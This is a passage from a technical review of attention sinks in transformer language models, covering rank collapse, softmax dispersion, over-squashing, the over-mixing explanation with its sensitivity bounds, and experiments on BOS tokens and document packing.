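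Wu and colleagues constructed an example with two tokens. The first is (0, 1) and never changes. The second is (−0.5, −0.866) and divides its attention evenly between the two. The value matrix leaves the first entry of a vector as it is and adds twice that entry to the second. Each layer then does the following to the second token:

- Averaging with the first token gives (−0.25, 0.067), which is a strong pull upwards.
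- The value matrix turns this into (−0.25, −0.433), which cancels the pull. The vector points in its original direction again but is only half as long.
- LayerNorm restores the length, and the token is back at (−0.5, −0.866).

The two tokens never converge. Without the last step, the vector would enter the next layer at half its length, so the cancellation would no longer be exact and the tokens would converge.

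Wu and colleagues generalized this to longer texts and showed that, with LayerNorm, suitable weights can keep the tokens at any rank from one up to the maximum. They also proved that the tokens still collapse exponentially despite LayerNorm if the value matrices only rotate or reflect vectors and no two tokens start out more than 90 degrees apart. In their simulations, the states that avoid collapse were stable but attracted only a fairly small range of starting points.

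They then ran 3,000 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia through versions of BERT with different parts removed. With attention alone, the token representations converged under every mask, though more slowly under the local ones. In models with random weights, adding only LayerNorm kept the distance between representations well above zero. In trained models, LayerNorm helped in combination with the other parts. Residual connections alone made the distance unstable in deep layers.

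They also examined complete trained models, including BERT and GPT-2. The tokens kept their full rank through all layers, although they increasingly pointed in similar directions. Complete collapse is therefore not something that these models suffer from. The more realistic worry is a partial loss of differences, and the theorems say little about how much loss a model can tolerate. The theory of Wu and colleagues covers only one head per layer and leaves out both residual connections and feed-forward networks. (An analysis from 2026 treats residual connections and normalization together.)

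### Why longer texts spread attention out

A long text can have a similar effect to a deep model. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if attention scores stay within fixed limits, the attention weights must flatten as the number of tokens grows, an effect called softmax dispersion.

The proof takes only a few steps. Suppose that all scores of a token lie between $m$ and $M$, and call the difference between these limits $\Delta$. The numerator of any attention weight is at most $e^M$. The denominator is a sum of $T$ terms, each at least $e^m$. Hence

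$$\alpha_{ij}\le\frac{e^M}{T\,e^m}=\frac{e^{\Delta}}{T}$$

If $\Delta$ stays the same, the upper limit on a token's weight is inversely proportional to the length of the text. A token's weight is largest when it has the score $M$ and all the others have $m$, which gives a slightly tighter limit of $e^\Delta/(e^\Delta+T-1)$.

Veličković and colleagues measured the spread of the scores in Google's Gemma 2B on a file of about 4,000 tokens of computer code. The spread averaged 5.69 across all heads, and $e^{5.69}$ is about 296. By the simple formula, a head with this spread can give a single token at most 0.296 of its attention in a text of 1,000 tokens. The tighter formula lowers this limit to 0.229. At 10,000 tokens, both limits are about 0.03.

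The same limit applies to sinks. To give the first token more than 0.8 of its attention, a head needs a spread of at least 8.3 in a text of 1,000 tokens and 10.6 in one of 10,000. The average head in Gemma 2B could not do this, but a head with the model's widest spread, 14.78, could put more than 99% of its attention on one token even among 10,000. Dispersion therefore affects typical heads at ordinary lengths, but affects the sharpest heads only in texts of millions of tokens. It may also partly explain why Gu and colleagues found lower sink rates in longer texts, especially at strict thresholds.

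The scores stay within fixed limits in a transformer with a finite vocabulary. Each token starts as one of finitely many vectors, and attention averages vectors, which can't produce a result outside the region they span. The feed-forward networks are continuous, so they map a bounded region to another bounded region. These limits hold for texts of any length, but they can be very wide. The theorem therefore shows that dispersion must happen in long enough texts, but these may be longer than the texts people use. It also doesn't apply to sliding-window heads, where the number of visible tokens stops growing.

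To test how dispersion affects a task, Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in a set and report which of ten classes it belonged to. The training sets had at most 16 items. Accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 81.3% with 256, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384, which is hardly better than guessing. The attention weights visibly flattened as the sets grew. But the task also gets harder, because the items' sizes are random numbers between 0 and 1. In a larger set the two largest are closer together, and the head may give the wrong one the highest score. Sharpening the softmax raised accuracy with 1,024 items only to 57.7%, which suggests that flat weights were not the whole problem.

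### Collapse in a single layer

If a head spreads its attention almost evenly, its output is close to the average of all the values, so tokens that can see the same text receive nearly the same output. A single layer can then make the tokens alike. In *Mind the Gap*, Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024) call this rank collapse in width, as opposed to collapse in depth.

One analysis covers an attention layer with random weights and no mask, whose input vectors are all at right angles to each other. The layer preserves what the tokens have in common. In every other direction, it scales the vectors by a factor proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens, so a text four times as long leaves differences half as large. The stable rank measures this effect. It is the sum of the squared strengths of all directions, divided by the largest squared strength. Four directions with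 strengths 1, 1, 1 and 1 have a stable rank of 4, while strengths of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.03. As the text grows, the stable rank of the layer's output approaches 1.

Nait Saada and colleagues found the same behaviour in untrained models of the BERT family with ordinary sentences as input, and adding residual connections and LayerNorm did not prevent it. Subtracting $1/T$ from every attention weight did prevent it, by removing the plain average from the head's output. Each token's weights then sum to zero instead of one, so this change also removes the constraint that Gu and colleagues linked to sinks.

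In one of their experiments, they replaced the attention matrix with one in which every token attends only to itself, so that no information passes between tokens. The stable rank still fell with depth, because multiplying vectors by one random matrix after another stretches some directions much more than others, until all the vectors line up along the same direction. At least in untrained networks, part of the collapse in depth does not come from mixing, so a sink could not prevent it. Training changes both the attention weights and the value matrices, so none of these rates applies directly to a trained model.

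### When the last word appears twice

Residual connections keep different tokens apart by carrying their old vectors forward, but they can't separate two tokens that start out the same. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, a year before Barbero's paper on attention sinks.

Barbero and colleagues compared a text with the same text after its last word is repeated. Because of the causal mask, the first copy of that word has the same vector whether or not a second copy follows, so this amounts to comparing the last two tokens of the longer text. They proved that the vectors of these two tokens become arbitrarily similar as the text before them grows, and called this representational collapse.

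A head with evenly spread attention shows the mechanism. Suppose the earlier tokens have an average value of 0 and the repeated word has a value of 1. If the first copy is token number $T$, its output is $1/T$. The second copy's output is $2/(T+1)$, because it also attends to the first copy. The difference is

$$\frac{2}{T+1}-\frac1T=\frac{T-1}{T(T+1)}$$

The difference is 0.082 for $T=10$, 0.0098 for $T=100$ and 0.001 for $T=1{,}000$. The residual connection adds 1 to both outputs, which doesn't change the difference. Many models store numbers in a 16-bit format whose values between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart. Beyond about 130 tokens, the difference is smaller than this spacing, so the two outputs can round to the same number. If they do, the model can't answer a question that depends on whether the word appears once or twice.

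In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found that the difference between the vectors was close to the limit of numerical precision after about 50 repeated 1s. The difference shrank more slowly when random digits came before the repeated digit. When they put a comma after every third digit, the vectors stayed well apart.

The theorem includes normalization, residual connections and feed-forward networks, so it models a real transformer more closely than most of the others do. But it assumes that information about position fades to nothing as the distance between tokens grows, and Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that other position encodings might avoid the collapse. A sink does not prevent the collapse by itself, because if both copies attend mainly to the first token, both receive nearly the same small update and remain as similar as before.

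### Over-squashing and the advantage of early tokens

The same paper examines how much each input token can influence the final vector of the last token, which the model uses to predict the next word. The idea comes from graph neural networks, where information travels along connections between points. A transformer is similar, with tokens as the points and attention weights as the connections. As a point takes in information from more and more others, it has to compress that information into a vector of fixed size, and some gets lost. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) gives this as the usual definition of over-squashing.

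To measure influence, Barbero and colleagues ask how much the last token's final vector $y_T$ changes when the initial vector $x_i$ of an earlier token changes slightly. For a model with $L$ layers, they arrive at an upper limit of the form

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial y_T}{\partial x_i}\right\rVert\le C\sum_{i\le k_1\le\dots\le k_{L-1}\le T}\bar\alpha^{(L)}_{T,k_{L-1}}\cdots\bar\alpha^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1}\,\bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}\,,\qquad \bar\alpha_{ji}=\frac{\alpha_{ji}}{\beta}+\mathbf 1(j=i)$$

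Each term of the sum is one path from token $i$ to the last token. At every layer, the path either stays where it is or moves to a later token, and it picks up the corresponding attention weight. The added 1 for $j=i$ comes from the residual connection, and the constant $\beta$ stands for the effect of normalization. (The paper writes the adjusted weight $\bar\alpha$ in three slightly different ways; this is the one that its proof leads to.)

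Paths can only move forward, so early tokens have many more of them. The table shows a five-token text and a three-layer model in which attention is always spread evenly. The last two columns give each token's share of the influence on the fifth token's final vector. In the version with residual connections, each layer averages a token's old vector with the head's output.

| Token | Number of paths | Influence without residual connections | Influence with residual connections |
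|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 10 | 21% | 20% |
| 3 | 6 | 8% | 14% |
| 4 | 3 | 3% | 11% |
| 5 | 1 | 1% | 22% |

Without residual connections, the fifth token has almost no influence on its own final vector. With them, its influence rises to 22%, and the middle tokens have the least. Language models show a similar U-shape when finding information in a long text, and do best when it is near the beginning or the end. Barbero and colleagues attribute the advantage at the beginning to the number of paths, and the advantage at the end to a learned preference for recent tokens. In the small example, residual connections alone are enough to produce an advantage at the end.

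Barbero and colleagues saw a related asymmetry in Google's Gemini 1.5 when they gave it long strings of ones with a single zero. The model did well at naming the first digit when the zero came first. But when the zero came last and they asked for the last digit, it began to answer "one" incorrectly at about 300 digits. It did better when the prompt included a hint to check carefully, or when the string alternated between ones and zeros.

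The formula treats the attention weights as independent of the tokens and replaces normalization with constants. It gives only an upper limit on a token's influence, so it can show that the influence is small but not that it is large. Influence depends on the attention weights as well as the number of paths. If the heads give ordinary tokens little attention, the paths between those tokens carry little influence, even if there are many. This reduces mixing, but it also makes it harder for information to reach the last token.

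The first token's share keeps growing with more layers. Barbero and colleagues proved that in a simplified model with the same attention weights in every layer, the final vector depends only on the first token as the number of layers goes to infinity. They regard this as an extreme case that many features of real models prevent. The same process drew all three tokens of the earlier example to 0, and averaging with the old vector only slows it, changing the factor per layer from 1/2 to 3/4.

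All of this can happen without a sink, since attention in these examples is divided evenly. The first token comes to dominate because its content spreads through the text layer by layer, whereas a sink passes on almost none of its content.

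## The over-mixing explanation (2025)

In 2025, Barbero and colleagues proposed that models learn attention sinks because sinks keep tokens from mixing too much. Their proposal linked the theorems about tokens becoming alike to the observation that many heads put most of their attention on a token that contributes almost nothing.

They argue that a model needs attention to make sense of a sentence, but each round of attention averages information across tokens, which makes their representations more alike. A deep model repeats this averaging many times, and in a long text each average tends to cover more tokens. Both can lead to over-mixing, where the representations lose differences that the model needs.

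A deep model trained on long texts would therefore benefit from a way to limit mixing. A sink can provide this, because a token that attends mainly to a first token with a small value norm keeps its vector almost unchanged. Barbero and colleagues compare this to mixture-of-depths, a design that lets some tokens bypass attention to save computation. A sink doesn't save computation, because the model still computes every score and weight.

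A sink's ability to limit mixing depends on its small value norm, which seems to be common. According to Su and colleagues, researchers have confirmed that sinks have small value outputs in BERT, image transformers, and the Llama and OLMo language models.

Barbero and colleagues also argue that any token in first position can act as a sink that limits mixing, whether or not it is the BOS token. This is probably because the causal mask stops the first token from receiving information from other tokens, so attending to it doesn't mix in information from them. If the fifth token were the sink, its vector could contain information from the first four, and every token that attended to it could pick up that information.

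The explanation predicts that sinks will be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues tested this on the Llama 3.1 family and on their own small models. They call sinks "necessary for effective long-context learning", partly because sinks are widespread and arise from training rather than design, which they take to mean that sinks must do something important. This is weak evidence by itself, since training can also produce side effects. Gu and colleagues' sigmoid models had almost no sinks and predicted text about as well as their softmax models, although the texts were short by current standards. The main evidence for over-mixing is therefore the mathematics and the tests.

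### How the two kinds of collapse are related

Barbero and colleagues proved that rank collapse, in which all tokens converge, implies representational collapse, in which the last two converge. More precisely, if the tokens' distance from the mean $\mu(X)$ is less than $\Delta/2$, the last two tokens are less than $\Delta$ apart.

The proof uses the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Here the detour goes through the mean $\bar x$:

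$$\lVert x_T-x_{T-1}\rVert\;\le\;\lVert x_T-\bar x\rVert+\lVert \bar x-x_{T-1}\rVert\;\le\;2\,\mu(X)\;<\;\Delta$$

The second step works because $\mu(X)$ combines the distances of all tokens from the mean, so no single token can be further from the mean than $\mu(X)$.

The converse is false. Take four tokens with the one-entry vectors 0, 5, 10 and 10. The last two are identical, so they have collapsed completely, but the distance from the mean is still 8.3. Similarly, when a text ends in a repeated word, its last two tokens can be nearly indistinguishable while the rest are well apart.

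Barbero and colleagues add that full rank collapse occurs only in simplified, linear models. They also note that the name is slightly misleading, since tokens can be very close together without the rank falling to one. The result places the two kinds of collapse in one framework, but it doesn't show that either occurs in real models or that a sink helps against both. A sink alone does not separate two copies of the same word.

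### Sensitivity as a sum over paths

Barbero and colleagues again measure mixing by how strongly the final vector of token $j$ responds to a small change in the initial vector of token $i$. The matrix of derivatives that describes this response is called the Jacobian. The limit in *Transformers need glasses!* applies to models with one head per layer, and Theorem 3.2 in the 2025 paper extends it to several heads per layer.

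The derivation begins with a single layer. Write $V_h$ for the value matrix of head $h$ and $\psi$ for the feed-forward network. Leaving out normalization, the layer computes

$$\tilde x_j=x_j+W_O\left[z_j^{(1)};\dots;z_j^{(H)}\right],\qquad z_j^{(h)}=\sum_{k\le j}\alpha_{jk}^{(h)}V_h x_k,\qquad x_j^{\text{new}}=\tilde x_j+\psi(\tilde x_j)$$

Now change $x_i$ slightly and treat the attention weights as fixed. The change reaches $\tilde x_j$ through every head, multiplied by the weight $\alpha_{ji}^{(h)}$ and the matrices $V_h$ and $W_O$. If $i$ and $j$ are the same token, the residual connection also passes the change on directly. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, so

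$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial \tilde x_j}{\partial x_i}\right\rVert\le w\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha_{ji}^{(h)}+\mathbf 1(i=j),\qquad w=\lVert W_O\rVert\,\max_h\lVert V_h\rVert$$

The feed-forward part can then enlarge the change by a factor of at most $1+\lVert\psi\rVert$. Here $\lVert\psi\rVert$ is the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two inputs. Collecting the constants gives a limit for the whole layer:

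$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial x_j^{\text{new}}}{\partial x_i}\right\rVert\le C\,a_{ji},\qquad a_{ji}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha_{ji}^{(h)}+\mathbf 1(i=j),\qquad C=(1+\lVert\psi\rVert)\max(1,w)$$

(Barbero and colleagues use $w$ where $\max(1,w)$ stands here, which is valid only if $w$ is at least 1.)

With several layers, the chain rule again gives a sum over all paths from $i$ to $j$, and each path contributes the product of its steps. If $C$ is now the largest constant of any layer, then

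$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert\le C^L\sum_{i\le k_1\le\dots\le k_{L-1}\le j}a^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}}\cdots a^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1}\,a^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

The paper's theorem and proof differ in how they count the residual connection. The theorem adds $1/H$ once, after summing the attention weights over the heads. The proof has $1/H$ inside the sum, so it is added $H$ times and comes to 1, as above. The proof is right. Suppose that a token attends only to the first token in all 32 heads of a layer, that the layer has no feed-forward network, and that $C=1$. The residual connection passes on any change in the token's vector in full, so the token's sensitivity to itself is 1, but the theorem's formula would limit it to 1/32.

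A path between two later tokens can't go through the first token, because the first token can't attend to anything after it. Attention to a sink at the first token therefore adds nothing to any such path. If each of the $H$ heads gives the first token a share $s$ of its attention, the weights left for the other tokens add up to $H(1-s)$ instead of $H$.

The 2024 paper addresses the problem of over-squashing, which is too little sensitivity to some tokens, while the 2025 argument is about too much sensitivity. The important factor seems to be the balance between what a token takes from others and what it keeps of itself, as a small calculation shows.

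### Ten layers with and without a sink

This example applies the formula from Barbero and colleagues to a case simple enough to solve exactly, though the example is not theirs. A text has three tokens, and the first is a sink whose value is zero. Each layer has one head and a residual connection but no feed-forward network, and the value of each ordinary token is its current vector. The second and third tokens each give the sink a weight of $s$ and divide the rest evenly among the ordinary tokens they can attend to.

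The second token can attend to no ordinary token but itself, so each layer multiplies its vector by $1+(1-s)=2-s$. The third token gives $(1-s)/2$ to the second token and the same to itself:

$$x_2'=(2-s)\,x_2,\qquad x_3'=\left(1+\frac{1-s}{2}\right)x_3+\frac{1-s}{2}\,x_2$$

With two layers and $s=0$, a change in the second token can reach the third token in either layer. The first-layer route contributes $0.5\times1.5=0.75$, and the second-layer route contributes $2\times0.5=1$. The third token's sensitivity to the second is therefore $0.75+1=1.75$. Its sensitivity to itself is $1.5\times1.5=2.25$.

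With ten layers there are ten such paths, one for each layer in which the change can move. They form a geometric series with the sum

$$(2-s)^{10}-\left(\frac{3-s}{2}\right)^{10}$$

The third token's sensitivity to itself is $\left((3-s)/2\right)^{10}$. The table gives both, along with the angle between the two ordinary tokens after ten layers if they start at right angles.

| Sink weight $s$ | Sensitivity to second token | Sensitivity to itself | Ratio | Final angle |
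|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 966 | 57.7 | 16.8 | 3° |
| 0.5 | 48.4 | 9.3 | 5.2 | 11° |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 36° |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 1.63 | 0.59 | 59° |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 87° |

The ratio is more informative than the raw sensitivities because normalization in a real model rescales the vectors. Without attention to the sink, the third token is almost 17 times as sensitive to the second token as to itself, and the two tokens point in nearly the same direction. With a sink weight of 0.9, the third token depends more on itself, and the tokens remain clearly distinct.

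Deeper models need a stronger sink for the same effect. To keep the ratio at 0.59, the sink weight must rise from 0.9 with 10 layers to about 0.95 with 20 and 0.993 with 126, the depth of Llama 3.1 405B. The attention left for other tokens must shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. This matches Barbero and colleagues' expectation that a deeper model needs more inactive heads, although a real model could also keep some heads fully active and switch others off.

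### Why the brake needs a residual connection and a small value

Without a residual connection, a strong sink speeds up the collapse, as in the earlier example with 95% of the attention on the first token. A perfect sink ($s=1$) completes the collapse in one layer, because every later token's new vector is then the first token's value.

With a residual connection and a sink value of zero, a perfect sink leaves every later token unchanged. But if the value isn't small, later tokens can become more alike. For example, if the second and third tokens start as (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the sink's value is (1, 1) in every layer, then after ten layers they are (11, 10) and (10, 11). They are as far apart as before, but both are much longer, and the angle between them has fallen from 90 degrees to about 5. Once normalization scales them back to their original length, most of the difference is gone.

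In this last case, the third token has received nothing from the second, so its sensitivity to the second is zero. The two have still become very similar, because the sink added the same vector to both. The limit in Theorem 3.2 doesn't capture this similarity, because it depends on the attention weights and the size of the matrices but not on the value of the sink. By that measure, a sink with a large value would limit mixing equally well. The reason for a small value therefore has to come from the other half of the argument, the need to keep tokens distinct.

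### What an upper limit can show

A sink lowers the upper limit on sensitivity, but not necessarily the sensitivity itself, which may already be far below the limit.

The limit can be so high that it rules out nothing that could happen in a real model. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, such as Llama 3.1 8B, the limits on one token's sensitivity to every token, including itself, add up to $33^{32}$, or about $4\times10^{48}$, even with $C=1$. If every head gives the first token 80% of its attention, the total for the remaining tokens is still $7\times10^{27}$.

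One reason is that the proof adds up the sizes of all contributions as if they pointed the same way, whereas in a real model they can cancel. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose one layer adds half of a number to itself, the next subtracts half, and the layers keep alternating. Ten layers then multiply any change by $(1.5\times0.5)^5$, or about 0.24, but adding up the sizes gives $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. The limit in the formula also grows with every head, but if models with more heads have a smaller output per head, the true sensitivity need not grow at all.

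All the numbers in the ten-layer example are positive, so nothing cancels and the limit is exact. Whether trained models behave more like that example is an empirical question. In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) found that a suitable value matrix could in principle counteract the mixing even when attention is evenly spread.

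### The part that runs through softmax

The derivation also treats the attention weights as fixed, although they depend on the tokens. If $x_i$ changes, its key changes, so later tokens attend to it more or less than before. Barbero and colleagues leave this effect out to keep the result readable.

For a single head and $i<j$, it isn't hard to include. Let $s_{ji}$ be the score that token $j$ gives to token $i$. Differentiating the softmax as well gives

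$$\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}=\alpha_{ji}\left[V+(v_i-z_j)\left(\frac{\partial s_{ji}}{\partial x_i}\right)^{\!\top}\right]$$

Theorem 3.2 covers only the first term in the brackets. The second term is the missing effect, which depends on how much the value of token $i$ differs from the head's current output. Both terms are multiplied by $\alpha_{ji}$, so a sink that takes attention away from token $i$ also reduces the missing effect, unless the second term grows enough to compensate. In this case, the omission doesn't reverse the argument that sinks reduce sensitivity, but the theorem is no longer a valid bound on the true sensitivity.

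A change in a token also alters its own query, and with it all of its attention weights at once. Emadi found an exact formula for how far the weights can move. If no score changes by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$, the changes in the weights add up to at most $\theta\varepsilon$, where

$$\theta=4\max_{S}\,p(S)\left(1-p(S)\right)$$

and $p(S)$ is the total weight on a group of tokens $S$. The factor $\theta$ is at its maximum of 1 when the tokens can be divided into two groups with half the weight each. Evenly spread attention over an even number of tokens allows this, but so do many uneven patterns. If one token has more than half of the weight, no such division exists, and $\theta$ is $4s(1-s)$ for a token with weight $s$. It is 0.64 for a sink weight of 0.8, 0.36 for 0.9 and 0.04 for 0.99.

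A strong sink therefore makes the attention pattern itself more stable, but a moderate one does little. Emadi saw this in models with 774 million parameters during the first 2,000 training steps. The largest weight a token assigned rose from 0.01 to 0.17 on average, but the median of $\theta$ stayed above 0.99. Only a minority of tokens had a $\theta$ well below that, and some of them gave almost 90% of their attention to a single token. The models had seen only 131 million tokens by then, so the share of tokens with a low $\theta$ may be quite different after full training.

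This analysis concerns very small changes. Replacing a word is a larger change, and it can shift a head's attention from the sink to the new word. The previously inactive head may then pass on a lot of information, which no derivative taken at the original text would have predicted.

The theorem describes the constant $C$ as the greatest Lipschitz constant of any layer, but *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. The theorem's proof avoids this problem by keeping the attention weights fixed, so that $C$ depends only on the matrices and the feed-forward network. In a real model, normalization keeps the inputs to attention within a fixed range, so a finite constant exists even when softmax is included.

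### Where the length of the text comes in

Barbero and colleagues write that their limit shows how depth, the number of heads and context length control sensitivity. Depth and the number of heads appear in the formula, but it supports the claim about context length less strongly than they suggest.

Because attention weights sum to one in each head, the numbers $a_{ji}$ for a given token $j$ always add up to $H+1$. Adding the limits for all tokens $i$ that could influence $j$ therefore gives

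$$\sum_{i\le j}\left(\text{limit for } i\right)=C^L(H+1)^L$$

The formula for the limit does not include the length of the text. In the ten-layer example with $s=0$, the third token's two sensitivities of 966 and 57.7 add up to about 1,024, which is $2^{10}$, and the total would be the same with a thousand ordinary tokens. A longer text has more paths, but each carries less weight, so the average limit per token falls as the text grows.

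Whether attention becomes more sensitive in longer texts depends on how sensitivity is measured. Emadi looks at the token that changes most and finds an upper limit on a layer's sensitivity that doesn't grow with length. In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) take the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all tokens, and include the effect of softmax. They proved that an attention layer's sensitivity grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt T$ for a text of $T$ tokens. In BERT and GPT-2, they measured growth of about $T^{1/4}$ on real text, so attention was about twice as sensitive when the text was 16 times as long.

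The combined measure can grow because one token can influence many others. If $T$ tokens attend only to the first token and its value changes by 1, each of them changes by 1, and the combined change is $\sqrt T$. By this measure, a sink looks like the worst case rather than a protection. A fixed BOS token avoids this problem because its value is the same in every text. The results of Castin and colleagues therefore don't straightforwardly confirm that longer texts need a sink.

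The prediction about length must rest instead on softmax dispersion, which Barbero and colleagues mention when they introduce their experiment on context length. If attention weights flatten in long texts, as Veličković and colleagues proved they eventually must, each head's output moves closer to a general average, which makes the tokens more alike. This argument is about similarity between tokens and doesn't use the limit on sensitivity.

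Dispersion also weakens sinks. Each time the text becomes ten times as long, a sink's lead in score over the other tokens has to grow by about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) to keep the same share of attention. The theorem shows that a model would have to learn such a lead to keep its tokens distinct with a sink, but not that training will produce this solution.

### Other ways to brake

Even if a model needs to limit mixing, it could do so with diagonal attention instead of a sink. Each token would then attend only to itself, so no information would pass between tokens. Súkeník and colleagues point out that earlier results on over-mixing do not exclude this alternative. In the formula of Theorem 3.2, diagonal attention and a perfect sink both make a token's sensitivity to all other later tokens zero, so the formula gives no reason to prefer the sink.

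A model could also make its heads weaker. Súkeník and colleagues note that a sink with a value of zero only rescales what the head would otherwise have produced. In the ten-layer example, a sink weight of 0.9 has the same effect as multiplying the output of a head without a sink by 0.1. Smaller value or output matrices would shrink the output for every token at once, much like the scaling of attention layers that Noci and colleagues recommended for untrained networks. The constant $C$ already allows for smaller matrices to some extent, and weight decay encourages them.

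A sink can make the reduction in mixing depend on the text, which smaller matrices can't do. Each token's query determines how much attention the first token receives, so the same head can leave one token almost unchanged and strongly update the next. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that acts after an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the BOS token. The theorem doesn't account for this flexibility because it takes the attention weights as given. Over-mixing can explain why a model would benefit from less mixing overall, but using a sink instead of uniformly weaker heads makes sense only if heads also need to be active for some tokens and inactive for others.

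## Tests of the over-mixing explanation: depth, context length and training data (2025)

The sensitivity bound is only an upper limit, so the evidence for over-mixing comes mainly from experiments. Barbero and colleagues tested a trained model, Google's Gemma 7B, with and without the BOS token. They also compared sink rates across models that differ in context length, size or how their training text begins.

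### One changed word in Gemma 7B

In the first experiment, Barbero and colleagues ran Gemma 7B on two versions of a text that differed only in one word, "greatest" or "best". They compared the token vectors at each layer to see how far the change spread, both with a BOS token in front of the text and without one. The change affected other tokens less with the BOS token, as the over-mixing explanation predicts.

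A second test examined the other half of the argument, whether tokens become alike. It measured the tokens' distance from their mean, $\mu(X)$, on addition prompts of increasing length. On longer prompts, softmax dispersion should pull the tokens together, and a sink should slow this down. Barbero and colleagues take both tests as evidence that the BOS token limits mixing.

The word test uses two words with nearly the same meaning, so it doesn't cover changes drastic enough to shift a head's attention away from the sink. The distance from the mean is also sensitive to massive activations. Suppose a text has 99 identical tokens of length 10 and a BOS token of length 1,000 in a perpendicular direction. The distance is then about 995, even though the other 99 tokens have collapsed completely. Comparing the distance with and without the BOS token is therefore informative only if the calculation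 excludes that token or if another token takes over its massive activations.

A more serious problem is that removing the BOS token may do more than remove the sink. If every text used to train Gemma 7B had a BOS token, the model may malfunction without one, and a malfunctioning model could spread small changes more widely for many reasons.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment that removes the sink but keeps the BOS token. It cancels the feed-forward network's contribution to that token in the layers where the token's massive activations arise, and leaves the rest of the computation the same. The sink rate then stays at zero in every layer. The intervention also removes compression, a state in which a few directions account for almost all the variation among the token vectors. The BOS token's enormous vector dominates this measure, so shrinking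 it changes the result whatever happens to the other tokens. The result is therefore not good evidence against over-mixing, even though over-mixing predicts that representations become less varied without a sink. A better test would repeat the word test under this intervention and compare only the ordinary tokens. Even then, the model would be running in a state that did not occur in training.

### What comes first in the training text

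Barbero and colleagues found in their own training runs that a model can fail badly without its BOS token. The runs concern packing, the way developers arrange documents for training. Developers usually join documents end to end and cut them into sequences of equal length, so a sequence can begin in the middle of a document. An end-of-sequence (EOS) token marks the end of each document, and some developers also put a BOS token before each one.

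Ordinary causal masking lets a token attend to earlier, unrelated documents in the same sequence, while intra-document masking limits it to its own document. In some runs, Barbero and colleagues also fixed a BOS token at the start of every sequence. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens each, and tested most of them both with and without a BOS token.

| Masking in training | BOS token in training | Test text begins with | Sink rate | Validation loss |
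|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | None | EOS token, used as BOS | 65.10% | 2.69 |
| Causal | None | Ordinary text | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| Causal | Always first | BOS token | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| Causal | Always first | Ordinary text | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Intra-document | None | Ordinary text | 28.23% | 2.67 |
| Intra-document | Before each document | BOS token | 83.33% | 2.67 |
| Intra-document | Before each document | Ordinary text | 50.24% | 2.68 |
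| Intra-document | Always first | BOS token | 90.56% | 2.67 |
| Intra-document | Always first | Ordinary text | 0.00% | 7.78 |

Removing the BOS token from a model trained with it always in first position eliminates the sink and raises the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, which takes the perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. If Gemma 7B behaves similarly, the word test compared a working model with one broken by the token's removal.

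As Barbero and colleagues expected, a model trained without a BOS token still forms a sink on whatever token comes first. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found something similar in seven published Llama and Qwen models. When they put each token of the vocabulary in first position, at least 98% of the tokens developed massive activations. Most of the exceptions were characters that appeared rarely in the training data.

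The packing runs may also explain why removing the BOS token affects published models so differently. In Kiya and colleagues' measurements, Mistral 7B lost nearly all its sinks, like the models trained with a fixed BOS token, while Llama 3.2 3B kept most of them, like the models whose first token varied in training.

Barbero and colleagues conclude that the formation of sinks during training "seems inevitable". Their table gives less support to the stronger claim that models need sinks to predict well. With intra-document masking, the sink rate was 28%, 83% or 91% depending only on how the BOS token was used, but the loss was 2.67 each time. If over-mixing were a serious problem for these models and sinks were the main protection, the model with the 28% rate should have done worse. A small model may need only a few sinks, or the model with the 28% rate may limit mixing in another way. The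 sink rate also counts only sinks at the first token, so it would miss any that form elsewhere.

One pair of rows separates the loss of sinks from a general failure of the model a little better. The model trained with a BOS token before each document, but not at the start of every sequence, had learned to handle sequences that begin with or without one. Removing the token lowered its sink rate from 83% to 50% but raised its loss by only 0.01. It would be useful to repeat the word test on this model, because it works almost equally well with and without the token.

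The difference between masks gives some support to the over-mixing explanation. Without a BOS token, the sink rate was 65% with causal masking and 28% with intra-document masking, which leaves each token less text to attend to. Less text should mean less mixing and less need for a sink. But adding a BOS token under intra-document masking raised the rate from 28% to 83%, so the BOS token had a larger effect than the amount of visible text.

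### Context length

To test the effect of context length directly, Barbero and colleagues trained models on sequences of 128, 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. They used the training setup of Gu and colleagues, with models of about 120 million parameters. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens, with the same number of tokens per step.

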